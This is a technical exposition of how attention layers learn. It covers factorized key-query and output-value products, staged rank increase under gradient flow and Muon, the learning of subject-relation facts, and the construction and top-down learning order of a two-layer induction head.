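In the one-matrix model, gradient descent changes the entries of W directly. An attention head instead stores its associations in the products W_K^T W_Q and W_O W_V, and training changes the individual factors. This takes fewer parameters when the head is narrow. With an embedding dimension of 512 and a head width of 128, a full matrix would have 262,144 entries, while the two factors together have 131,072. However, the product's rank, the number of its nonzero singular values, can't exceed the head's width of 128.

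Within that limit, a product of matrices can equal any matrix, but gradient descent follows a different path when it trains the factors than when it trains a single matrix directly. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites earlier work on linear attention (attention without the softmax) in which key and query weights followed markedly different learning trajectories when merged into one matrix than when kept separate.

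### How a small component grows

Write W = U V^T, and let G be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W, which is the write that W would receive if we trained it directly. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dU/dt = G V and dV/dt = G^T U

Each factor's change is multiplied by the other factor, so if both are zero, neither changes, however large G is. The zero matrix is therefore a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions lowers the loss.

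Now take a single component of W, an outer product of two unit vectors with strength s = ab, where a is its size in U and b its size in V. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as s increases. Then

da/dt = gb and db/dt = ga

Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2gab, so their difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. This is the balance law. The strength itself grows at the rate g(a² + b²). If the factors start out equal, they stay equal, a² + b² is 2s, and

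ds/dt = 2gs

As long as g is constant, s grows exponentially from its starting value s_0 and reaches 1 at the take-off time

t = log(1/s_0) / (2g)

For s_0 = 0.0001, this is about 46 when g = 0.1, 92 when g = 0.05 and 184 when g = 0.025.

Without the factorization, ds/dt would be g, and the three components would reach a strength of 1 after about 10, 20 and 40 time units. The order and the ratios of these times are the same as in the product, but the weaker components are further along when the strongest one reaches 1. They are at 0.5 and 0.25 in the directly trained matrix, compared with 0.01 and 0.001 in the product.

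### Plateaus and rises in rank

In a real run g shrinks as the model learns. The simplest case is a squared-error loss, ½ Σ_x p(x) ‖u_correct − W e_x‖², with orthonormal keys and values. Every pair then has a target strength of 1, and g = p(x)(1 − s), so

ds/dt = 2p(x) s (1 − s)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that passes one half at almost exactly the take-off time. The table shows three pairs over time, with frequencies 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, all starting at 0.0001. The last column is the stable rank, which counts the components of comparable size. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest singular value.

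| Time | Strength at frequency 0.1 | At 0.05 | At 0.025 | Loss, as a share of its initial value | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 98% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.688 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 48% | 1.00 |
| 75 | 0.997 | 0.153 | 0.004 | 35% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.688 | 0.015 | 17% | 1.47 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.153 | 10% | 2.02 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.688 | 1% | 2.47 |
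| 300 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0% | 2.99 |

The matrix is close to rank one until about time 75, then close to rank two around time 150, then rank three. The loss falls in uneven bursts but never quite flattens between them, because the starting value of 0.0001 is not small enough. Starting from 10^(−12) delays the take-offs to times 138, 276 and 553 but doesn't lengthen the climbs. The three components still take only 22, 44 and 88 time units to climb from 10% to 90% of their targets, so the loss now stays near 43% of its initial value from about time 150 to 250, and near 14% from about 300 to 510.

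If the strengths start at 0.1 instead, the second component has already reached 0.25 when the first reaches one half, so the stages overlap. A plateau appears only if both factors start small. If a = 1 and b = 0, the strength s is zero but a² + b² is 1, so s immediately starts growing at the rate g, as in a directly trained matrix.

The strengths also have to differ. Two pairs with the same frequency and the same starting strength rise together, so the rank goes up by two. Random initial weights make little difference. If two pairs both have frequency 0.1 and one starts out twice as strong, it rises only 3.5 time units before the other, much less than the 22 that each rise takes.

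All this assumes that each component has its own direction in the space between the two factors, which isn't true of random weights. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that gradient descent from small weights first aligns the factors with each other and with the target, while the loss is still almost flat. The components then separate as in the table.

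### What cross-entropy changes

Unlike squared error, cross-entropy on consistent answers sets no finite target. For a pair with two possible answers and margin m, the growth equation becomes

dm/dt = 2√2 p(x) m / (1 + e^m)

Direct training gives 2p(x)/(1 + e^m). The extra factor √2 m is a handicap while the margin is below about 0.7 and an advantage from then on. At frequency 0.1, with the product starting at s_0 = 0.0001, the times needed are:

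| Margin | Direct training | Product of two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 67 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 762 | 208 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 8,900 |

The factorized matrix therefore starts learning later than a matrix trained directly, but then overtakes it. Late in training, e^m/m grows in proportion to t, so the loss falls as 1/(t log t) instead of 1/t, as in the attention layer of *Muon Learns Facts Better*.

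The plateaus still occur, because they come from the early phase, when the softmax is far from saturated. But a learned component keeps growing slowly through the next plateau, so the weights never stop at the saddle points that the squared-error analysis relies on, which complicates the proofs.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extended the staged picture from linear networks to nonlinear ones. Its theorem covers any smooth network whose output depends on its weights only through products u_i v_i, with all initial weights of size about α. As α shrinks, gradient flow spends nearly all its time near a sequence of stationary points, each with at most one more nonzero product than the last. The first plateau lasts about log(1/α)/g, where g is the largest initial gradient with respect to any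 product, which matches the take-off formula with s_0 = α². The length of the jump that follows doesn't depend on α.

A transformer fits this description if its attention matrices are diagonal and only those matrices are trained. Each stage then raises the rank of one key-query or output-value product, in one head of one layer, by at most one. Because the network is nonlinear, learning one product can change the gradients on all the others. The proof therefore recalculates at every stage which product will grow large first, given how much each small product has already grown.

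The theorem also assumes that no two products take off at the same moment, which is again the condition of distinct strengths. No pair may start with |u_i| = |v_i|, because a pair with equal sizes and the wrong combination of signs shrinks to zero and stays there. Each stationary point must be a strict local minimum for the products that are already active, and small disturbances must not change where a jump ends up. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these last two conditions numerically on a single attention head learning to imitate another. Cross-entropy on consistent answers has an exponential tail, and they point out that such losses can violate the strict-minimum condition because the weights may not converge to a finite value.

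In larger experiments, they dropped most of these restrictions and trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam, cross-entropy and full matrices in all layers. Initial weights at normal scale already have high rank, so they measured the stable rank of the change in each product since the start of training. This stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with the rank of the initial weights. The growth was easier to see on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In a six-layer vision transformer, smaller initial weights gave lower final ranks and more clearly separated components, as the theory predicts.

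The effect of the initial scale is better evidence of factorization than a slow rise in rank, which can also occur in a directly trained matrix because it learns frequent pairs before rare ones. In the three-pair example, direct training from W = 0 gives a stable rank of 1.31 at the first step, which then climbs towards 3. A smoothly rising curve, averaged over heads, also doesn't show the discrete stages described in the theorem.

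More recent papers examine when the key and query matrices start to grow. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), they stay near their small initial scale while the other weights grow. Once the rest of the network is nearly stationary, the equations for their training become linear. Both matrices, rescaled to a fixed norm, then approach rank one if the matrix that drives their growth has a single largest singular value. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar second saddle point, which the attention weights leave along a rank-one direction that favours frequent tokens, so the first pattern attention learns in this model reflects token frequency.

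Factorizing the output-value product can also affect how the query-key product trains. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) fixed the share of attention on what it calls distinct tokens, as opposed to common ones, and trained only the output-value weights. When the output-value product was factorized, the loss came close to zero even at a share of 0.2. A loss this low leaves little to gain from sharper attention, and in full training the share tended to stabilise at values such as 0.4.

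### Attention patterns that appear one at a time

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) tests the staged picture more cleanly, using data in which the experimenter controls the strengths. Each token in the generated sequences depends on the previous 12, which are divided by position into three groups of four. Each group influences the next token through its own matrix, and a group with a larger matrix is more important. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by giving each group its own head.

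All three heads begin by attending to the most important group. Later one head shifts to the second group while the other two stay on the first, and eventually each head attends to a different group. To check that the predictions change in the same stages as the attention maps, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that had access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model first, then the 8-token model, then the 12-token one. At each stage the full model had learned both which tokens to attend to and how to use them.

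Several variations bear on the conditions for stages:

- With a smaller gap in importance between the groups, the stages overlapped more.
- With equal importance there were two stages instead of three. Random differences decided which pattern came first, and the other two then appeared together.
- Smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. With all of them at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and learned only the first pattern.
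- Smaller training sets reduced the number of stages. With 600 sequences, the model gave the third group very little attention even after it had started to overfit.

Replacing W_K^T W_Q with a single matrix made no significant difference, so the stages here can't come from the factorization of the key-query product. A head's contribution to the scores is its attention pattern multiplied by its output-value matrix, and merging the keys and queries leaves this product in place. Each factor learns slowly until the other has begun to pick out something useful.

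The theory uses a simplified regression task with squared error, in which the loss becomes that of factorizing a three-way table of numbers. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if the heads start out identical, each converges to the most important position and supplies an equal share of its contribution. Using an approximation in which the remaining heads adjust instantly, they then prove that a head that starts to leave this position can go on to learn the second position. While it is leaving, it still attends partly to the old position and adds an unwanted term there, which the other heads cancel by learning its negative. The trained transformers showed the same cancellation, although they used cross-entropy. Their task was random enough that the best scores for the next token were finite, so this particular objection to cross-entropy matters less than it would for facts with a single answer.

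### Relations before subjects

Facts such as "the capital of France is Paris" depend on a subject (France) and a relation (capital). Nichani and colleagues study how a single linear attention layer learns to combine the two. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant noise tokens. The score of answer a is

Σ_z W_KQ(z) W_OV(a, z)

summed over the tokens z in the prompt. W_KQ(z) is the attention that token z receives, and W_OV(a, z) is the support it gives to answer a. The model merges keys with queries and outputs with values, yet the score is still a product of two trained numbers, and a balance law holds for each token:

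W_KQ(z)² − Σ_a W_OV(a, z)² = constant

Nichani and colleagues start this difference at a small positive value. The attention weight W_KQ(z) can then never reach zero or change sign, which helps them prove that the loss converges to zero.

Near the start of training, the weights for each token grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the token's frequency times the distance between the distribution of answers that occur with it and the uniform distribution. Suppose there are 16 subjects and 4 relations, and each relation has 8 possible answers, evenly spread. The rate is then about 0.077 for a relation and 0.029 for a subject. A relation appears four times as often as a subject, but its rate is only about 2.6 times as high, because a subject narrows the 32 answers to 4 while a relation narrows them to 8.

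Nichani and colleagues prove in their sixth theorem that training goes through a separate stage, which they call the hallucination stage, if all facts are equally frequent, the initial weights are small enough, and there are many more subjects than relations. In this stage, the model has already learned which answers go with each relation, but its weights for subjects and noise tokens are still close to zero. When asked for the capital of France, it therefore gives the capital of a random country.

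In the paper's experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at the value for guessing among all answers, levelled off at log 8, or about 2.08, and then fell to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for that many relations and answers, so this stage evidently appears under much weaker conditions than the proof needs. A head with softmax attention and random embeddings also learned the relations first.

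*Muon Learns Facts Better* quantifies the gap for S subjects and R relations when every fact has a different answer. Li and colleagues restrict the weights to a symmetric family in which all subjects share the same two numbers and all relations share another two. Gradient flow keeps the weights in this family. The probability of the correct answer is then the product of a subject part and a relation part, and the time to learn each part has a formula. Up to logarithmic factors, the subject part takes on the order of √(S/R) times as long to learn as the relation part.

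The square root comes from the same two effects. Each subject is rarer than each relation by a factor of S/R. But a subject leaves only R possible answers, while a relation leaves S, so the subject's error vector is longer by about √(S/R). This reduces the subject's overall disadvantage to a factor of about √(S/R). With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives a ratio of 2, and the simulation gave about 2.

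### Muon raises components together

Under gradient flow, a small component grows slowly because its gradient is small. Muon discards the gradient's size, which removes the cause of this delay. For a single component, a and b both rise at a fixed rate until their product s reaches its target, so s grows as (√s_0 + t)² rather than exponentially.

Muon reverses the order in which components are learned when their targets differ in size. Take two components with targets of 4 and 1 under an unweighted squared error, both starting from 0.0001. Gradient flow brings the larger to half its target at about time 1.3 and the smaller at about 4.6. Under spectral flow, the small-step limit of Muon without momentum, the smaller reaches its full target at about time 1 and the larger at about 2. Dragutinović and colleagues estimate that a component with target m takes time of about 1/m under gradient flow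 and √m under spectral flow. They also show that gradient flow trains the heads of a linear attention layer one after another, while spectral flow trains them all at once. For associations that differ in frequency but have equal targets, as in the three-pair table, Muon would finish learning all the components at the same time.

Rhee and colleagues confirm this pattern for a target matrix with 32 components of unequal size. Under Muon's balance law, a − b stays constant instead of a² − b². This law holds only once the factors have aligned, whereas the law for gradient descent holds from the first step. Both methods end with nearly balanced factors if the initial weights are small.

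The factors also take time to align under Muon. When they are wide enough to represent the whole target, their misalignment with each other falls as t^(−4). When they are too narrow, the difficulty is finding the target's largest components, and the misalignment falls as t^(−2(1 − 1/r)), where r is the ratio of the two competing components. This is 1/t for r = 2, and alignment stalls when the components are equal. Rhee and colleagues derive these rates from small solvable examples, which they compare with simulations, but give no general proof. Their version of Muon has no momentum or weight decay and computes the singular values exactly.

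As with noisy labels, Muon's fixed-size steps keep overshooting a finite target unless the learning rate shrinks. Here, halving the rate at every step is enough. Adam falls between the two methods. In the matrix factorization experiments of *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), Adam shortened the delays between components, while Muon almost removed them until each component approached its target.

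For the facts with subjects and relations, Li and colleagues prove that spectral flow reduces the ratio of learning times from order √(S/R) to a constant, up to logarithmic factors. Under spectral flow, the output-value update strengthens subjects and relations at the same rate. The key-query update has a fixed total length, and most of it goes to whichever of the two has been learned less. In the simulation with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio was close to 1, and it stayed there as they varied both numbers between 4 and 1,024, while the ratio for gradient flow followed the square-root law. They found the same scaling when they trained the same layer with random batches and momentum, outside the symmetric family.

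Under sign descent, whether subjects or relations are learned first again depends on the embeddings. Li and colleagues worked out the learning times for eight combinations of embeddings, some with a separate coordinate for each token and some with every token spread evenly over many coordinates. Depending on the combination, subjects took longer than relations by a factor of order √R, took about as long, or were faster by a factor of order √S.

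They also trained a 35-million-parameter Pythia model on 49,152 invented facts, six about each of 8,192 people. With all three optimizers, nearly all the errors came from confusing one person with another, not one type of attribute with another, as expected with far more people than attribute types. These errors hardly fell until about step 10,000 under SGD. They fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000, all three had similar accuracy, so on this task Muon shortened the stage of plausible wrong answers without changing how many facts the model eventually learned.

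## Building an induction head from three stored mappings

Once a story has introduced a character called Mira Voss, "Voss" is a good guess after the next "Mira", even if the pair appears nowhere in the training data. An induction head makes this kind of guess. If "a b" appeared earlier in the sequence, it predicts b when a appears again. Its weights can store a way to find b and copy it, even though they can't store a pair that was absent from training. Bietti and colleagues show that three associative memories are enough for this.

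### Pairs that change with every sequence

The training data mix character pairs that are stable across sequences with pairs that hold only within one sequence. The tokens are the 65 characters in a small Shakespeare corpus. Most characters are drawn at random, weighted by how often they follow the previous character in Shakespeare. But each sequence also has a few trigger tokens, and the same output token follows a given trigger throughout the sequence. The experimenters chose new output tokens for each sequence, usually drawing them uniformly from all 65 characters. For example, s might follow every t in one sequence, and Q might follow every t in the next. The triggers are either the same few characters throughout the dataset or chosen at random for each sequence.

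The first time a trigger appears, the model can only guess which token follows it. From the second time on, the context completely determines that token, so accuracy on these later output tokens measures in-context copying. An ordinary two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer predicted over 99% of them correctly with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer transformer predicted about 55% correctly.

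### The simplified model

To make the role of each matrix visible, Bietti and colleagues then froze most of the network. Superscripts give the layer.

| Part | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Embeddings e_v, unembeddings u_v and position vectors q_t | Random, frozen |
| Query matrices of both layers | Identity matrix, frozen |
| W_V^1 and W_O^1, the first layer's value and output matrices | Random, frozen |
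| W_V^2, the second layer's value matrix | Random, frozen |
| W_K^1 and W_K^2, the key matrices | Trained |
| W_O^2, the second layer's output matrix | Trained |
| W_F, a linear feed-forward matrix after the second attention layer | Trained |

With the query matrix out of the way, the attention score that the current position t gives to position s is x_t^T W_K x_s. Write R_1 for the frozen product W_O^1 W_V^1 and R_2 for W_V^2. The following weights then produce an induction head:

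W_K^1 = Σ_t q_t q_(t−1)^T

W_K^2 = Σ_a e_a (R_1 e_a)^T

W_O^2 = Σ_v u_v (R_2 e_v)^T

The first-layer key matrix pairs each position with the one before it, so every position copies the previous token. The copy passes through R_1, which maps the embedding e_a to a different vector, R_1 e_a, that can represent "the previous token was a". The second-layer key matrix pairs each possible trigger token a with R_1 e_a, so when a appears again, it attends to the token that followed the earlier a. The output matrix maps the attended token to a prediction of the same token.

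Each stored pair gives an attention score of 1, which is too weak in a long sequence. At position 256, a score of 1 against 255 zeros gets only about 1% of the attention, and a score of 7.7 is needed to get 90%. Training therefore has to make the entries of both key matrices several times larger than written here.

### One sequence, step by step

Take the sequence "c a b d a", for which the next token should be b. Assume all the vectors are exactly orthonormal and the key matrices are large enough to concentrate attention fully. The vector after a layer is the sum of the columns up to that point.

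| Position | Token | Input | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | e_c + q_1 | R_1 (e_c + q_1) | u_c |
| 2 | a | e_a + q_2 | R_1 (e_c + q_1) | (u_c + u_a)/2 |
| 3 | b | e_b + q_3 | R_1 (e_a + q_2) | (u_c + u_a + u_b)/3 |
| 4 | d | e_d + q_4 | R_1 (e_b + q_3) | (u_c + u_a + u_b + u_d)/4 |
| 5 | a | e_a + q_5 | R_1 (e_d + q_4) | u_b |

In the first layer, position 5 contains q_5, which W_K^1 pairs with q_4, so position 5 copies from position 4. Position 3 copies from position 2 in the same way. This is the important step because position 3 now holds both e_b and R_1 e_a.

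In the second layer, position 5 contains e_a, which W_K^2 pairs with R_1 e_a. Only position 3 contains that vector, so position 3 gets all the attention. R_2 and W_O^2 map the e_b there to u_b and the other three parts to zero, because W_O^2 stores no pair for those parts. The final score is 1 for b and 0 for every other token.

The tokens at positions 2, 3 and 4 haven't appeared before, so they have no match. Attention from these positions is spread evenly and adds a useless average. Position 1 has no predecessor and can only copy itself, as if c had followed c. A sequence that starts with a trigger therefore contains one false match.

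### Why random matrices can do the remapping

Untrained matrices work for R_1 and R_2 because multiplying an embedding by a random matrix produces a vector of similar length that is nearly orthogonal to every embedding, including the original. Specifically, if R is a d-by-d matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/d, and x is an embedding of length one, then Rx has length close to one and is nearly orthogonal to x and the other embeddings.

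1. Each coordinate of Rx is a weighted sum of random entries with variance 1/d. There are d coordinates, so the squared length of Rx is close to 1.
2. The inner product of Rx with any fixed vector y of length one is Σ_ij y_i R_ij x_j. This has mean zero and variance 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d, the same as the overlap between two random embeddings.

R_1 is a product of two random matrices, and the same argument applies to each in turn. Because R_1 never changes, R_1 e_a is the same vector every time a appears, so W_K^2 can learn it like any other key even though the vector is arbitrary.

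The head needs some remapping. If R_1 were the identity, position 5 would hold e_a + e_d after the first layer, and nothing would distinguish the current token from the previous one. If every token could be a trigger, position 5 would match itself best, and the head would predict a and d equally.

### What a single layer lacks

An attention score compares the vector at the current position with the vector at the attended position. Before any layer has run, the vector at position 3 encodes only b and its position, so it contains no information about the a that came before. The prediction depends on three things (the current a, the earlier a and its successor), and Bietti and colleagues suggest that the one-layer model struggles with this three-way dependence.

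Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer must be very large to solve the task exactly. Their proof uses sequences that alternate markers with bits and end in a question mark. One earlier marker is also a question mark, and the correct answer is the bit right after it. A head's output is a weighted average over positions, so it splits into a contribution from the bits and a contribution from the markers. The bits' contribution is the same wherever the earlier question mark stands, so it must carry enough information to recover any of the bits. The number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of precision per number must therefore grow in proportion to the sequence length. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length.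 *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result to predictions that depend on the last several tokens instead of one.

The theorem doesn't explain the 55%. One head with 128 dimensions at 32-bit precision can carry 4,096 bits, while 128 characters from a vocabulary of 65 contain only about 770, so a one-layer model of that size might be able to solve the task in principle. Its failure probably has more to do with whether training can find a solution.

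A single layer is enough if its input already includes the previous token. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) build their model this way in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, which replaces the whole first layer. They also show that the same attention matrix can store a different solution, based only on position. In their training sequences, the trigger appears twice, and there are as many irrelevant tokens before the first trigger as between the answer that follows it and the second trigger. If the second trigger is at position 13, the answer is always at position 7, so the model can pair those positions without matching any tokens. This shortcut fails on sequences with unequal gaps, and Kawata and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns it when the training gaps vary too little. In the sequences Bietti and colleagues use, triggers appear at irregular positions, so such a simple positional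 rule wouldn't work.

### Competition with the global pair statistics

Most characters in the data aren't triggers, and for them the model needs the Shakespeare statistics. The feed-forward matrix can store these as log-frequencies:

W_F = Σ_x Σ_y log π(y | x) u_y e_x^T

where π(y | x) is how often y follows x in the fixed statistics. The model adds this matrix's output to the head's. If the triggers are always the same characters, W_F can simply leave them out, and the head alone decides what follows them. With random triggers, any character may be a trigger in one sequence and an ordinary character in the next, so the two predictions compete.

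Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, work out the sum for a closely related model. When the attention is sharp, and apart from the false match at position 1,

score of y after a = log π(y | a) + τ × (share of earlier a's that y followed)

where τ is the strength of the head's output matrix. Logarithms of frequencies are never positive, so the global store can only hold answers back. (A pair that never occurs would get a score of minus infinity, so Wang and Sato give such pairs a small minimum frequency.)

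Suppose that h follows a 30% of the time in the global statistics and b only 0.1% of the time, but b has followed every a so far in this sequence. Then b beats h in this sum only if τ is greater than log 300, or 5.7. The head has to be stronger when the successor is rarer globally. If b followed a 10% of the time globally, a τ of 1.1 would be enough.

An ideal model would instead rely on the head when the copied token is surprising and mostly ignore it otherwise. Suppose one character in 13 is a trigger, a trigger produces *b* with probability 1/65, and *a* has appeared once, followed by *b*. If *b* normally follows *a* 0.1% of the time, seeing the pair raises the probability that *a* is a trigger from 8% to 56%. If *b* normally follows *a* 30% of the time, that probability falls to 0.4%, because the pair was likely to occur anyway.

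The trained models behaved more like this ideal than like the fixed sum. Bietti and colleagues observed that the model usually predicted the head's token, except when that token was already among the top global predictions, in which case the model tended to follow the global statistics. They suggest that the feed-forward layer learns to use the head's output as an additional input, so the matrix W_F above only approximates what training produces.

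Wang and Sato also tested conflicts within the context. They trained a two-layer model on pairs of capitals and countries, then gave it 1,000 prompts in which one capital appeared with two different wrong partners. The more often a partner appeared, the more often the model chose it. The model was more likely to fall back on a stored pair when the two partners were equally frequent, as the formula predicts, because each then receives only τ/2. It was also more likely to do so when one partner took up almost the whole prompt. The formula allows this if that partner's stored frequency is too low for even the full τ to raise it above the stored answer.

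Feed-forward and attention layers seem to take on different roles without anyone imposing the split. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) found that feed-forward layers tend to learn simple pair statistics, while attention layers handle predictions from context. They found a similar split when they removed parts of Pythia models.

### Relative positions and longer sequences

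After training, the simplified model's three matrices looked much like the construction, with the intended pairs dominating each one. Pairs for rare triggers were weaker in W_K^2, as were pairs for late positions in W_K^1. The model learned similar associations when Bietti and colleagues also trained the embeddings, added normalisation and used a nonlinear feed-forward layer. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the copying from the previous position, while several second-layer heads shared the matching.

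The weak late positions follow from how W_K^1 is built. It needs a separate pair for every position, and gradient descent has little reason to write the late ones, because most triggers first appear early. Wang and Sato avoid this by encoding distance instead of absolute position. From position t, an earlier position s appears as its token embedding plus a vector r_(s−t) for the distance between them, while the current position supplies only its token embedding. The first-layer key matrix becomes

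W_K^1 = Σ_v e_v r_(−1)^T

which pairs every token v with "one step back". The other two matrices stay the same. For sequences of 256 characters, this replaces 255 pairs, one per position, with 65, one per character, and a character's pair can improve wherever that character appears.

In the experiment, both versions trained on 256-token sequences. The relative version stored over 90% of its first-layer pairs. The absolute version failed to store most pairs for positions beyond 128, although it had trained on those positions.

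They also trained both versions on 128 tokens and tested them on 256:

| Accuracy on output tokens | First 128 positions | All 256 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Relative positions | 87.3% | 89.7% |

The absolute version could not learn pairs for positions absent from its training data, and its first-layer attention stopped locating the previous token after about position 100. Its accuracy fell by only a few points because the first layer needs to work only once per trigger. If a trigger first appears at position 20, position 21 holds the remapped copy, and the second layer can attend to it from every later occurrence of the trigger. The errors should therefore come mainly from triggers that first appear late.

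With relative positions, the first-layer lookup works at new positions but depends on the current token, so a token that never appeared in training has no stored pair and doesn't attend to its predecessor. The absolute version can handle such a token if its position is familiar. Wang and Sato also show that a model can do without position vectors if it has three layers, the first of which reconstructs each token's position for the other two.

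## The order in which an induction head is learned

An induction head needs three stored mappings. W_K^1 links each position to the one before it, W_K^2 links each token to a remapped copy of itself, and W_O^2 turns the attended token into a prediction. Bietti and colleagues found that training stores W_O^2 first, then W_K^2, then W_K^1, which is the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. They call this top-down learning. It happens because each matrix gets a useful gradient only once the matrices after it have learned something.

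### Recall probes

Accuracy alone doesn't show how far each matrix has got, because the head predicts well only when all three work. Bietti and colleagues therefore test each matrix separately with a recall probe. They list the pairs that the matrix should store, look up each key, and check whether the correct value gets the highest score:

R(W) = (intended pairs that W recalls) / (all intended pairs)

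The probe for W_O^2 tests 65 pairs, one per character, so a random matrix would score about 1.5%. The probe for W_K^1 tests 255 pairs of neighbouring positions, and a second version tests only the early ones. The feed-forward matrix W_F stores frequencies instead of single answers, so its probe measures the average KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions of W_F alone and the true pair frequencies.

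A recall probe depends only on rankings, so a pair counts as stored even if its margin is far too small to concentrate attention in a long sequence. A matrix can therefore have high recall well before the head works.

### The freezing experiments

To study the induction head alone, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix and computed the loss only on output tokens from a trigger's second occurrence onwards. The model had d = 128, and each training step used 512 new sequences of 256 characters with five random triggers each. They froze some matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 steps, then trained them too.

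| Frozen until step 300 | Result during those steps |
|---|---|
| W_O^2 | Neither key matrix learned its pairs |
| Both key matrices | W_O^2 learned its pairs, but accuracy stayed low |
| W_K^1 | W_K^2 learned fairly easily |
| W_K^2 | W_K^1 had more difficulty |

The clearest result, in the first two rows, is that the key matrices can't learn without W_O^2, although it can learn without them. Lack of data doesn't explain their failure, since 300 steps cover about 39 million characters. The right pairs already appeared in an estimate, made from only tens of thousands of characters, of what W_O^2 would store in its first gradient step.

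The order in which the two key matrices are learned is less strict. W_K^2 was easier to learn without W_K^1 than W_K^1 was without W_K^2, but training both together worked better still. Bietti and colleagues suggest that each matrix makes the other easier to learn once both have begun to form. Within W_K^1, pairs for the first 64 positions formed much faster than pairs for later positions.

Freezing one matrix shows what another can learn without it, which may differ from what happens when all the matrices train at once. But the probes behaved similarly in the fuller version of the model, in which every parameter trained from the start.

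### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues prove in their third theorem that three gradient steps, one on each matrix in this order, are enough to build the head in a simplified setting. For example, in a sequence of T = 256 tokens, the trigger a might appear at positions 20 and 256, with the answer b at position 21. The model then has to predict b after position 256.

1. The first step trains W_O^2. Attention is still almost uniform, so W_O^2 receives an average of the whole sequence. When the answer is b, that average is certain to include b, while no other token is more common than usual. Over many sequences the other tokens cancel, just as an irrelevant position does, and the step links the remapped b to the answer b. With N possible tokens, this pair has a strength of about η/(NT).

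2. The second step trains W_K^2. The loss would fall if the last position attended more to position 21, because W_O^2 now turns the b there into the right answer. Position 21 differs from most others in how much it contains of R_1 e_a, the remapped trigger. The first layer averages all tokens up to each position, so R_1 e_a has a weight of 1/21, or 0.048, at position 21. Its average weight over the whole sequence is only 0.010. The gradient therefore pairs the current token a with R_1 e_a.

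3. The third step trains W_K^1. The second layer now looks for R_1 e_a, but every position from 20 onwards contains some of it. Position 21 would stand out more if it copied from position 20 alone. The trigger appears at different places in different sequences, so the gradient writes a pair for each position t and its predecessor.

After the first step, the model is close to guessing because W_O^2 raises the scores of all tokens in the sequence equally. It is usually wrong after the second step too, when attention covers everything since the first trigger. Accuracy improves only after the third step, although the first two store most of what the head needs.

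In the third step, the score for position t and its predecessor is proportional to

P(first trigger at t − 1) × (1 − 1/t) / t

If the first trigger is equally likely to appear anywhere, the pair for position 10 is about 18 times as strong as the pair for position 200. This is one reason W_K^1 learns early positions faster. With Wang and Sato's relative positions, the same three steps give a link that doesn't weaken at later positions.

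### Why the dependence runs one way

The gradient of W_K^2 contains W_O^2 as a factor, because a change in attention affects the loss only through what W_O^2 does with the attended token. This gradient is zero if W_O^2 is zero. If W_O^2 is random, it is nonzero but doesn't favour the correct pairs. The gradient of W_K^1 contains both W_O^2 and W_K^2.

W_O^2 depends much less on the key matrices than they do on it. Attention weights always add up to one, so an untrained attention layer still passes on an average that contains the answer, and W_O^2 can learn from that average. The key matrices can't learn while W_O^2 is still random.

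The same dependence explains why the output matrix starts to change before the attention weights in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, where all the matrices train together from zero. That result doesn't involve a complete induction head.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem simplifies both the training and the model:

- It fixes the order in advance. Each matrix takes one step while the others stay still, so the theorem shows that this order can work, not that joint training follows it.
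- The gradients are population gradients, which means they average over infinitely many sequences and have no sampling noise.
- The embeddings and their remapped copies have so little overlap that interference is negligible. This requires a large d, but the proof doesn't say how large.
- Each sequence has one trigger, all tokens are equally common, and the loss counts only the prediction after the trigger's second appearance. There is no feed-forward matrix.
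- In the second step, the keys contain only what the first layer added, while the queries and values contain only the original input. In the third step, the first layer uses positions to direct attention and tokens as the content to copy.
- For the third step, the proof replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation. It also treats the model's predictions as uniform guesses throughout.

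The proof also needs the vocabulary size N to be much larger than the sequence length T. After the second step, the correct pairs in W_K^2 have scores proportional to 1/T, and the error is at most proportional to T/N. Ignoring constants, the correct pairs are guaranteed to stand out only if N is well above T², which is about 65,000 for sequences of 256 tokens. The experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters, so the theorem doesn't strictly explain them. Bietti and colleagues note that part of this error bound is crude, so the mechanism may work well outside the proven range.

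### Why global pairs come first

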